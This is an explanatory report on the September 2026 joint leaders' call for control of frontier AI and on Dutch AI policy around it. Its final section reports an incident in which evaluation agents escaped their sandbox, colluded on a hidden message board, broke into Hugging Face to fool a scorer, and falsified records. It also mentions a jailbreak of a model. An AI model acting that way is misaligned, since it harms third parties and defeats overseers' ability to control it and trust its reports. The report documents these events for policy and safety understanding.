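# The call for control of frontier AI that the Dutch government published in September 2026

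## What the call says, who signed it and how it came about

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on its website. Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the joint statement, which is about 240 words long. Prime Minister Rob Jetten signed for the Netherlands. The signatories ask AI companies to test their most advanced models before release and to let outsiders evaluate them. They ask governments to work on common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to explore setting up an international institution.

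Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, jointly launched the call. Their offices released it in the late afternoon of Monday 21 September, a day before the Dutch page appeared. The Netherlands neither wrote nor initiated the call, though a hurried reader could think so from *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* on the technology site The Next Web, where Stanciuc (2026) wrote of a statement "released today by the Dutch government". Jetten is seventeenth on the list of signatories, which puts the Norwegian and Finnish names first and the rest in nearly alphabetical order of country.

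A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The signatories don't define the term or name any model or developer. The call is a joint statement, a text in which several leaders publicly take a position together, and signing one creates no legal duty. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a later joint statement from November, is labelled "Diplomatic statement". In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, an article by Eriksen (2026) for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Malcolm Langford, a professor of law at the University of Oslo, says the September call contains no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions, only a promise to want to make rules, "not the rules themselves". "Promise" overstates it, because the signatories undertake nothing in their own names. They call on companies,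 governments in general and the UN's members, and they belong to the last two groups themselves.

### The text in order

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full English text and the first list of names. The signatories begin with two short sentences saying that AI could improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies, then move straight on to risk. The Paris Declaration covers the benefits at much greater length and gives safe adoption as its ambition.

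The signatories give two reasons for concern. The first is a run of recent events in which capable AI systems got around safeguards in testing, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The signatories give no dates or names for these events. The second is a warning from leading scientists and executives that development could move faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. This language is mild for its time. Eriksen describes weeks in which prophecies of the end of the world had dominated talk about AI in Norway, but the call contains no probabilities or scenarios and does not mention extinction.

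The call uses the word "must" four times. Industry, governments and society must act now, and "we" must address the risks and strengthen oversight without leaving some countries further behind in access to the benefits. The leaders also write that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that people must develop and use it in line with international law. Neither of these last two demands is addressed to anyone in particular, and the call sets no consequence for failing to keep AI under control. The demand on international law is easier for a government to sign, because it requires only compliance with existing law. The demand for control gave the call its title, and "direction, oversight and control" is broad enough to cover anything from a person approving each of a system's actions to a person being able to switch it off.

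After a line of welcome for "recently launched initiatives", which they leave unnamed, the signatories come to their demands.

The signatories want companies to "develop transparent safety protocols", meaning written procedures for finding and handling the risks of their models. These protocols should include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model's abilities and behaviour before the company releases or uses it. Independent evaluation means assessment by people who do not work for the developer or answer to it. The evaluators should be qualified and have "sufficient access to assess risks", but the signatories do not specify who decides what is sufficient. A company can require its own staff to run a test, but only a legislature or regulator can make the test "mandatory" in the ordinary sense. The signatories ask no legislature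 for a law so, read strictly, they want companies to impose the requirement on themselves.

The call asks more of governments and regional organisations. They should "further develop and coordinate common standards" and be more open, among other things by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also "ensure" that every region can draw on scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The call doesn't define a serious safety incident, so this report uses the term for an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or acts outside the limits set for it. The word "further" implies that some of this work already exists. The obvious regional organisation is the European Union, whose Commission president signed the call. Its AI Act regulates the development and use of AI systems throughout the Union. The Dutch minister Willemijn Aerdts opened a public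 consultation on the national bill to implement the act in April 2026, as Digital Government's *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open* (2026) announced.

Evaluation that governments trust also exists to some extent, at AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. At the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, a group of governments agreed to link such institutes in a network that would share information about models' capabilities and limitations and, in the words of the UK government, monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The Netherlands had no such institute when Jetten signed. According to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026), he had said only four days before the release that he wanted one. In much of this second demand, then, the signatories are asking for more of what some of them already do. The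 exception is access for all regions. The leaders use the firmest verb in the demands, "ensure", for this item, which is probably the most expensive, but they mention no sum, donor or date.

The call gives the members of the United Nations the largest task, but in the weakest terms. They are to build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models pass certain levels of ability. A government could meet this request by joining a working group that ends up advising against any new institution. It could also argue that the existing mechanisms suffice, since the call tells members to build on them.

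The call uses weaker verbs for its more ambitious proposals. Companies should "develop" something, governments should "coordinate" something, and UN members should "explore" whether to create something. The most likely reason is the range of signatories. Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates differ considerably in how they regulate technology and how much they favour international supervision, but all of them could quickly agree to "explore". This is an inference from the list of signatories and the timetable; the initiators have not said so.

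### Harder words in the press

Stanciuc followed most of the text closely, including the words "consider establishing" for the institution. But the signatories want an institution that can "enable verification", while her version has a body that would "verify compliance". Verification means that others check whether a state or company does what it has declared or promised. An institution can enable this by working out methods, settling what counts as evidence or giving national institutes a channel for comparing results, and it can leave the checking to those institutes. A body that verifies compliance does the checking itself and reaches a finding. Compliance also presupposes a rule that somebody has accepted, and the call contains no such rule.

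The Norwegian news agency NTB went further in a fact box that NRK published on the evening of the release, in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). According to the box, the institution would be able to summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, it would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated response, in this case a meeting. NTB turned this threshold into a limit that may not be passed. AI models, mostly those of private companies, cross capability thresholds, but the fact box had states crossing the limits. The English wording would also allow a meeting of any states with an interest in the matter, while in the fact box the states summoned are those accused of crossing the limits. A Norwegian reader would have pictured a tribunal. A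 week later, Eriksen's article carried the same box on the same page as Langford's remark that the call contains no obligations.

Other reports shifted the wording slightly in the same direction. The news agency AFP, in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), reported that the leaders urged "binding safety measures". The word "binding" does not appear in the call, and the closest term is "mandatory", used awkwardly in the demand on companies. In the headline of Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders "seek" a UN-backed body, while the picture caption has the more careful "possible UN-backed institution". "UN-backed" also adds slightly to the call, since the signatories ask UN members to look into an institution but do not say that it should belong to the UN. The summary line of Digi.no's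 *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) describes Støre and Stubb as behind an initiative for "international control" of AI, whereas the call refers to human control.

The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish-language press release of 21 September, quotes Stubb encouraging UN members to act so that there will be international bodies that set standards, follow up on their verification and convene states at the thresholds. The quotation leaves out the English text's word "explore" and turns one possible institution into several bodies. The release also lists independent auditing among the things companies should accept, though the word "auditing" does not appear in the English text. Anyone who worked from Stubb's summary would have written a firmer story than the English text supports, so the journalists are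 not solely to blame. Stubb's version is good evidence of what one initiator hopes for, but the other 21 signed the milder wording.

### From phone calls to a published text

The call came together quickly. In the second week of September Evan Hubinger, a team leader at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. By then more than a thousand AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow development down, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all issued warnings. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), an NTB interview of 16 September, Støre said the state would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their own products. He said he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about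 a political response and expected to discuss it with them at the UN General Assembly the following week, but he did not yet mention a joint text.

In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 23 September, Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported that Støre had texted Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, to bring him into the plan. Støre said Carney answered within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Støre was describing his own exchange and its date is vague, but the story fits the pace of the other diplomacy. Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland, while Macron's government pressed the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. Carney also had his own proposal for a global "technology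 stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported on 17 September that the Netherlands planned talks with like-minded partners on the margins of the General Assembly.

Zeff and colleagues describe a club of Western presidents and prime ministers behind the push. That description fits the text messages better than it fits the list of names, which includes 20 countries. Most people would not call seven of them Western (Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates).

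Stubb's role is less clear. Both governments present him as joint initiator, and Finland is the only country with two signatures, his and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's, possibly because the Finnish constitution has the president lead foreign policy together with the government. In public, Stubb said people should be in the driver's seat and framed the choice as one between competing, cooperating and a third option, with cooperation the right one. In the Finnish release, the third option is to withdraw, but in the Norwegian press release, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen quote it, it is to slow development down. On the Norwegian wording, Stubb favoured cooperation over a slowdown on the same day that Støre said the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control. The call does not resolve this difference. It mentions pace only once, when reporting warnings from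 scientists and executives, and does not demand a slowdown.

Torgeir Micaelsen, the Norwegian minister for digitalisation, defended the call on NRK that same Monday. When asked what an appeal changes, he conceded that it was a fair question. He said governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they have, because a few companies in a few countries do the most advanced research.

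The call was timed for the UN's high-level week. Støre said in the release that he would press the matter that week, and the General Assembly's general debate opened on Tuesday 22 September, the day of the Dutch publication. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) covered that day's speeches. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, and Donald Trump, whose country had not signed, rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Security Council held its session on AI on Wednesday. If the first phone calls date from about 16 September, the initiators had only about five days to collect 22 names.

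### The list of names

These are the signatories on the day of release, in the order of the published list, except that Finland's two names share a row.

| Country or institution | Signatory | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Jonas Gahr Støre | Prime minister |
| Finland | Alexander Stubb; Petteri Orpo | President; prime minister |
| Australia | Anthony Albanese | Prime minister |
| Bahrain | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani | Foreign minister |
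| Canada | Mark Carney | Prime minister |
| Denmark | Mette Frederiksen | Prime minister |
| Estonia | Kristen Michal | Prime minister |
| European Commission | Ursula von der Leyen | President |
| Germany | Friedrich Merz | Chancellor |
| Iceland | Kristrún Frostadóttir | Prime minister |
| Ireland | Micheál Martin | Prime minister |
| Kazakhstan | Kassym-Jomart Tokayev | President |
| Kenya | William Ruto | President |
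| Latvia | Edgars Rinkēvičs | President |
| Moldova | Maia Sandu | President |
| Netherlands | Rob Jetten | Prime minister |
| Singapore | Lawrence Wong | Prime minister |
| Spain | Pedro Sánchez | Prime minister |
| South Africa | Cyril Ramaphosa | President |
| Türkiye | Hakan Fidan | Foreign minister |
| United Arab Emirates | Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Deputy prime minister and foreign minister |

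The call has 22 signatories. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and the other 21 represent 20 countries because two of them are Finnish. The Finnish release also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. Stanciuc wrote of 21 countries and the Commission, most likely because she subtracted the Commission from 22 and missed the second Finn. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) has 21 in its headline but 22 in its web address, presumably from an earlier draft. Eriksen's summary has "Støre and 22 other world leaders", which would make 23, but the article later gives 22. AFP's "more than 20 countries" is correct only if the Commission is counted as a country.

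Eight of the 20 countries belong to the European Union: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 19 EU members did not sign on the first day. The president of the Commission did, but her signature does not commit them. France was among the 19, despite Macron's talks with Carney. On 22 September Stanciuc still listed it among the AI powers that had not signed, with the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India.

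The statement remains open for endorsement by leaders of other countries, according to a note below the list of names on the Finnish president's page. By 24 September a changed list was in circulation. It added four EU countries, Austria, France, Luxembourg and Romania, and omitted two of the original countries, Denmark and Bahrain.

Additions are to be expected on an open list, but the omission of Frederiksen and Bahrain's foreign minister remains unexplained. A withdrawal by two governments within three days would be news, especially for Denmark, a Nordic neighbour of both initiators. A mistake in copying the names could also explain the omissions, and the two may have different causes. Eriksen's NRK article still listed both politicians on 28 September, but it included none of the four newcomers, so NRK had evidently reused the names from the day of release. Only a dated statement from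 the Danish or Bahraini government, or from the two initiators, would settle the matter.

Until then, any count of signatories has to be given with its date. On 21 September, the signatories were 20 countries and the Commission. From 24 September, the number of countries is 22 if Denmark and Bahrain really left, and 24 if they did not.

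## Why the Netherlands signed and published the call

Jetten explained his signature in a post on X. Its main points appear in *Doodeng* (2026), an opinion piece on Dagelijksestandaard.nl, a website that opposes him. He wrote that the rapid rise of AI brings great risks, that "a small number of companies and countries" now set its direction, and that this has to change and become fairer. He argued that governments should steer AI together, guided by democratic legitimacy and public values. The piece also mentions an event that the Netherlands organised during the General Assembly to argue for strict oversight, human direction of AI and the application of international law.

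The post combines a worry about danger with a complaint about who gets to decide, and Dutch AI policy in 2026 reflects both concerns. The government wants limits on dangerous AI, but it also wants Dutch companies and public bodies to have assured access to the most capable models, whatever a foreign government or supplier decides. The call is mostly about limits, although the Dutch debate in the months before it was largely about access, which became a more urgent issue after two American models stopped working.

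### The loss of access in June

On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an export-control decision by the US government. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had earlier shared Mythos, which is good at finding weaknesses in software, with selected organisations in vital sectors so that they could repair their systems before attackers struck.

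Members of parliament reacted within days. On 16 June, Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* that the House of Representatives ask the government to take the lead, with European partners, in improving the conditions for building leading frontier models, including computing infrastructure, research and talent. They argued that the availability of a strategic technology must not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. The motion does not mention safety, testing or supervision. Such a motion is a political request and does not bind the cabinet. The printed text gives no vote result, so it does not show whether a majority agreed.

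A day later Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (2026), two members of parliament for D66, Jetten's party, submitted 23 questions in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*. They asked whether Dutch users had lost a frontier model purely because of a domestic American decision, with no European say and no appeal, and wrote that Anthropic had cut off people without American citizenship. In the government's answers of 31 August, Aerdts (2026) confirmed the abrupt loss but added that it applied to all users, which seems to include Americans. If so, the cutoff did not single out Europe. That weakens the members' description of access as a means of geopolitical pressure, though a Dutch firm that relied on the model would have been disrupted either way.

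The two members also wrote that the shutdown followed from a jailbreak of Mythos, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Aerdts neither confirmed nor disputed this. If they were right, a government had stepped in because a powerful model had proved unsafe, which is roughly what the signatories of the call want governments to be able to do. The Dutch government experienced it as a loss of access, because a single government had made the decision without telling anyone in The Hague beforehand.

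Aerdts conceded most of the premises. She agreed that the cabinet had received no warning, that the Netherlands depends on American providers for the most advanced AI, and that no European model matches Fable and Mythos. But she played down the damage, writing that the restrictions had recently ended and that a ban on one model has little effect on competitiveness as long as enough good alternatives remain. She added that openly available models are getting close to the best closed ones, and that much of what a system can do comes from the software around the model.

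This reassurance holds only if a ban affects one supplier at a time. The members had asked whether OpenAI's and Google's models carried the same risk, and Aerdts answered only that similar decisions could have a different impact in future. She did not say how many of the good alternatives are also American. On computer security, she cited independent research that found other models can also detect vulnerabilities. But she accepted that companies without the most advanced models could eventually fall behind in finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

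Aerdts's practical answers were modest. The Dutch cybersecurity act, in force since 15 August, requires vital organisations to have their own continuity plans, and she did not consider it the state's job to write exit strategies for them. The cabinet keeps its analyses of strategic dependence confidential. The members had also asked the cabinet to reconsider joining the European tender for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for which the EU has a fund of €20 billion. Aerdts still thought the market should pay for them in full. In the March letter that the members were challenging, the Dutch government had pointed to a smaller project, an AI factory in Groningen, to which it was contributing €71 million of a total of just over €200 million.

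The Netherlands had also told the European Commission that it was interested, with reservations, in the Frontier AI initiative. France and Germany are working with the Commission on this plan for a public-private organisation that would develop advanced AI systems in Europe.

### The international strategy of 3 July

Between the questions and the answers, three ministers sent the House *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, a strategy for Dutch AI policy abroad. Its three goals are competitiveness, sovereignty, and responsible and safe use. It discusses access to the most advanced models in the chapter on sovereignty and limits on risk in the chapter on safe use. The ministers call full independence neither feasible nor desirable. They want to reduce the riskiest dependencies and work with EU partners to secure access where Europe lacks advanced AI of its own, "with safeguards for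 safety, reliability and protection of fundamental rights".

The ministers give frontier risks little space. They list AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation, systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, changes in warfare, the energy use of data centres and damage to human autonomy. Of these, unpredictable behaviour comes closest to the break-ins by AI systems that alarmed the call's signatories. Elsewhere the ministers make two commitments that go further. They want to explore international oversight of powerful AI infrastructure with like-minded countries, such as compute governance, the supervision of AI through the chips and data centres it needs. They also want international agreements on the safe development of AI, access to it and its use, with transparency and an effective response to crises.

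The strategy expresses less confidence in international institutions than the call does. The ministers write that many more forums are now trying to agree on responsible AI, but that these efforts are often fragmented and the main players want different things, so the agreements have had less effect than they should. The Netherlands will therefore concentrate its diplomacy on a few coalitions and processes. It will judge multilateral initiatives critically on what they add and where they overlap, and will press for simplification.

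Eleven weeks later Jetten signed a call for UN members to explore another institution. The two positions are formally compatible, since exploring an institution doesn't commit anyone to creating it. But an official applying the July criteria would first have questioned whether it would overlap with existing ones. The most likely explanation for the change is that warnings from inside the AI companies reached the Dutch newspapers and parliament in September. By then the cabinet had reason to want a visible position, and joining a Norwegian and Finnish text was a quick way to get one.

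### Whether the two aims fit together

The government's official view is that dependence on American companies does not prevent the Netherlands and the EU from regulating AI. Aerdts (2026) made this case to a committee of the House in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, on the day of the Klos and Dassen motion. She cited the AI Act, which covers every AI system on the EU market regardless of where its developer is based. The ministers also make the usual argument that the EU's market of 450 million fairly prosperous consumers is large enough for its rules to have effects worldwide.

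That argument works for suppliers who want to sell in Europe and whose government lets them. Aerdts made it four days after Anthropic had switched off two models because of a decision in Washington. European rules played no part in the June case, so it doesn't strictly refute her, but it shows that a large market helps little when the obstacle is on the supplier's side. A company that found European tests too slow could also release its model later in Europe, or never, and Dutch users would then lose access because of rules their own government had supported.

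The aims depend on each other in one respect, because a government can't test a model it can't access. Oualhadj and El Boujdaini pointed out that the British institute examines frontier models through access agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the Netherlands has no independent capacity to do so. Dutch officials have to rely on what others tell them about models that Dutch hospitals and banks may be using.

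The remedy Klos and Dassen proposed, a European frontier model, is harder to reconcile with limits. It would make Europe less dependent, but it would also add another developer to the race, and a developer that is behind has a strong incentive to hurry. The government would then be asking for strict tests while hoping that the model it supports passes them quickly.

The aims conflict most when one side sets the limits alone. Europe risks getting models late if it alone imposes strict tests, and it loses access without a say if Washington alone decides which models are too dangerous to supply. Common limits would largely remove both problems, which is the strongest argument for a country like the Netherlands to sign an international call. This argument is an inference from the policy as a whole, though Jetten came close to making it when he complained that a few companies and countries were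 setting the direction.

The committee asked Aerdts at what point the government would stop the development of AI. She answered that the AI Act prohibits certain uses and puts extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but that "there is no limit at which AI development is banned". She said the cabinet would follow developments closely and adjust. Three months later, the prime minister signed the call, which discusses levels of AI ability at which states should at least hold a meeting.

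### Jetten's promise and the safety institute

On 17 September Jetten said he wanted to talk with like-minded countries, including EU countries, around the UN General Assembly about making the guardrails and rules for AI much stricter. Nieuws.nl noted that China and the United States were not joining. According to The Hague Insider, he wanted a coalition of European countries to move faster on international rules. These reports do not mention the Norwegian and Finnish text, which he signed within days.

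Jetten also backed a Dutch AI safety institute that day, in response to a proposal by Laurens Dassen, who leads the pro-European party Volt and co-wrote the June motion. Jetten would prefer to set it up with countries such as France, the United Kingdom and Germany, which already have one. Sharing an institute would save money and scarce staff, and might give the Netherlands some benefit from the agreements that others have already made with developers. But it would leave open who decides which model to examine first.

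Dassen deserves credit for the prime minister's answer, but the idea of an institute was older. In June, Aerdts told the House committee that the Delta Institute, which was behind a national plan for AI of November 2025, was already working out plans for an "AI impact and safety institute" to inform politicians about the effects of AI on society. On 17 June, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini had asked for an institute with testing powers. In the July strategy, the ministers promised to explore whether a Dutch institute was desirable and feasible. They also said they would seek to join the international network of such bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

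The exploration has been slow. On 31 August Aerdts expected an advisory report in September, after which the cabinet would decide on the institute's tasks, powers and resources, taking existing advisory bodies into account. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that, as of 6 November, the report was due in December and the cabinet was still considering whether to have an institute at all, although Jetten had sounded as if that was settled. The example for the institute is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models itself. An institute that followed the Delta Institute's plan would usefully inform politicians about social effects, but would do little for the independent evaluation that the call demands.

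### The November letter and the €120 million

On 18 June, Dassen published a paper on how politicians should steer AI. The Dutch government's *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026) followed on 25 September, three days after the call appeared on its website. In it, the cabinet agreed with Dassen that the country should use the opportunities of AI while keeping control of its effects.

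The Dutch government gave its fuller answer on 6 November in the *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 28-page letter to parliament whose subtitle means "choosing AI for everyone". The cabinet opens by arguing that today's choices will determine the country's position in AI and how much influence it keeps over the technology. The rest of the letter is built on three pillars, which IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) lists as responsible development, access to advanced technology with safeguards for its use, and steering the transition in line with public values.

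The cabinet names Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as "middle powers" it wants to cooperate with, alongside the EU countries. Of these four, only Canada and Singapore were among the first signatories of the call. The cabinet also wants stable relations with the United States and China, and notes that the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure. The middle powers can help the Netherlands ask for rules. The United States switched off Dutch access in June, but the Netherlands can't replace American models in the near future, so it has good reason to stay in Pax Silica.

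The letter's only new funding is €120 million, which the cabinet had already set aside in September. The money becomes available in 2027 and pays for Dutch participation in a European AI project. According to IO+, it should help develop technology and infrastructure and strengthen the Dutch and European AI value chain, the series of suppliers from chips to applications. Neither IO+ nor Gore-Langton names the project. It could plausibly be the Frontier AI initiative, because the Netherlands was looking into contributing to it at the end of August, but an ordinary industrial programme would fit the value-chain description just as well.

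The money goes to capacity and access. The cabinet says that infrastructure, talent and research need more "targeted and structural investment" but gives no amounts, and the letter includes no budget for the safety institute. Plans for computing power and data centres will follow in the first quarter of 2027. Dassen told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the letter was a "toothless tiger", because AI can't be a top priority without a budget. His criticism is fair as far as the money is concerned. A testing institute would cost far less than a gigafactory, so it seems to lack funds because the cabinet is undecided rather than because it can't afford one.

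On the same day, the cabinet replied to two outside documents, the Delta Institute's plan and Europe 2031, a scenario in which Europe becomes irrelevant if it stays on its present course. In its reply, *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), the cabinet took their shared message to be that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their own future. "Control" here means Europe's control over its position in the world, whereas the call is about human control over AI.

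### Who would supervise AI under the Dutch bill

The national bill for the AI Act will assign supervision to existing regulators, each in its own field, so that companies deal with an authority they already know. Where no regulator is responsible, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, with a director for AI, takes the lead. It also coordinates the whole system with the Digital Infrastructure Inspectorate. Digital Government said in April that after the consultation closed on 1 June, the bill would go to the Council of State, which advises on legislation, and then to the House.

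The bill chiefly concerns applications, such as a system that selects job applicants, where the AI Act leaves most supervision to member states. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their makers must provide technical documentation, and for the most powerful models they must also assess systemic risks and look for vulnerabilities. So even when the bill becomes law, the Dutch state will depend mainly on the Commission to supervise the frontier models that the call is about.

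### Dutch policy against the call's demands

| What the call asks | Dutch policy up to early December 2026 | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Companies test models before release and admit independent evaluators | EU law makes developers of the most powerful models assess their risks | The Dutch institute that could test such models is still under study |
| Governments coordinate standards, share incident reports and give all regions access to expertise | The strategy supports technical standards, a network linking standards bodies and policymakers, and access to AI's opportunities for countries without AI capacity | The strategy names no channel for sharing incident reports |
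| UN members explore an international institution | The strategy supports agreements among like-minded countries and oversight of computing infrastructure | The strategy is sceptical of overlapping forums and has no design for a new body |

The Netherlands does best on standards. The ministers see that technical standards largely determine what a rule means in practice and also determine who can enter a market, so commercial and safety interests align here. The Dutch can also press their views when they chair the Council of Europe in 2027 and hold the EU presidency in 2029.

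On the first demand, Jetten asked companies for something that his own government couldn't yet help to provide. A country can ask for independent evaluation without hypocrisy even if it doesn't do the evaluation itself, but the institute is the obvious test of how serious the Dutch government was in signing. On the third demand, the call goes further than Dutch policy. Another cabinet may soon take over that policy, and it would inherit a non-binding statement. NPO Radio 1's *We zitten aan het Amerikaanse AI-infuus* ("We are on the American AI drip"), an undated podcast announcement, described Jetten's cabinet as on the verge of falling.

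### Reactions in the Netherlands

The sharpest criticism came from Dagelijksestandaard.nl, which called the signing terrifying and a direct attack on freedom on 22 September, the day of the Dutch publication. It argued that "public values" is a code word for progressive orthodoxy, and that Jetten wants a "digital Ministry of Truth" to decide which models citizens may use, so that AI can't contradict the government on nitrogen, energy or immigration.

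Little of this has a basis in the call. The signatories demand nothing about political opinions in a model's answers and don't propose a licence. Even the phrase "state control" appears to be the site's own, because its account of Jetten's post puts only the words for frontier AI in quotation marks. But the call doesn't define "control", and that vagueness invites suspicion as well as support.

A better objection in the piece is that mandatory testing costs money, which a large company can bear more easily than a small independent group that publishes its model for anyone to use. The Dutch government has its own reasons to care about this, since in August Aerdts cited open models as one reason that losing an American model was bearable, and the July strategy promotes open and European language models. A testing duty that only the largest companies could afford would increase the dependence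 that the House complained of in June.

The closest thing to a government reply predates the call. When Aerdts presented the AI Act bill in April, she argued that people will only take the opportunities of AI if they trust that its use is safe, and that clear rules leave room for innovation and entrepreneurship. Her argument addresses the developers' worry, at least in principle, but not the concerns of readers who fear censorship.

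The technology expert Bert Hubert was the guest on the NPO podcast, invited to discuss why European companies are so easy to hack and what happens if they all start using American AI as well. These questions again concern access to AI, but also security.

Members of parliament had begun raising concerns about AI safety before the call. On 10 September, Stoffer, of the small orthodox Protestant party SGP, asked the government about an Anthropic researcher's resignation and an Anthropic employee's warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Aerdts (2026), also writing on behalf of the minister of justice and security, replied in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s* on 26 October, long after the prime minister had signed the call.

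On 25 September, Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, put questions to five members of the government on behalf of the Party for the Animals in the Senate. He noted that in December 2024 the Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator had concluded that AI acting on its own and gaining control over people was no threat to national security "for the time being". They had expected the main danger to come from malicious people using AI. Nicolaï asked whether there was reason to revise that judgement after the incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and entered other companies' systems.

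A draft act on the intelligence services describes their security task as investigating persons and organisations. Nicolaï then asked who or what the services would investigate if the danger came from a model doing something its developer never intended, and whether they could start an urgent inquiry if such a system began to attack Dutch infrastructure. He also asked which Dutch and European authorities may order an immediate stop, and under which legal provisions.

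## The reasons the call gives for acting now, and what it means by control

The signatories make their case for acting in four sentences and cite no evidence. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Capable AI systems have recently got past safeguards in testing and entered real systems without permission.
2. Leading scientists and executives warn that AI could develop faster than people learn to manage its risks.
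3. Therefore industry, governments and society must strengthen oversight now, without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

The first premise is about events, so it can be checked. The second is about what some people say, so it supports the conclusion only as far as their warnings are credible. The argument also lacks a reason why governments should strengthen oversight when the companies could repair their own safeguards. The condition about the gap between countries doesn't follow from the premises either. It was probably included because of who signed, since a country with no frontier developer has little reason to support limits that leave it further behind.

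### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident from July 2026 matches nearly every part of the first premise. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. The evaluation used tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. Some of these agents got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with the evaluation.

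The best account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, read messages and transcripts from 7 to 13 July, and published their findings on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

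Early reports, including Nolan's, said the agents were stealing the answers to the test. METR found that the agents most often gave a different motive in their written reasoning. The test's designers estimate that some 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. Within hours, these agents had found a way to produce valid answers without solving the task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

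OpenAI's instructions had restricted each agent to one specified weakness in its target. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because it would help the group look for a way to cheat. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. Readers commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* picked out one agent that had refused and had called the activity malicious. One reader wanted the agent's name published so that people could honour it.

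Some agents also falsified their own records. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small trials of the technique. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a short summary with the same title that the agents were targeting the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

### What one incident can support

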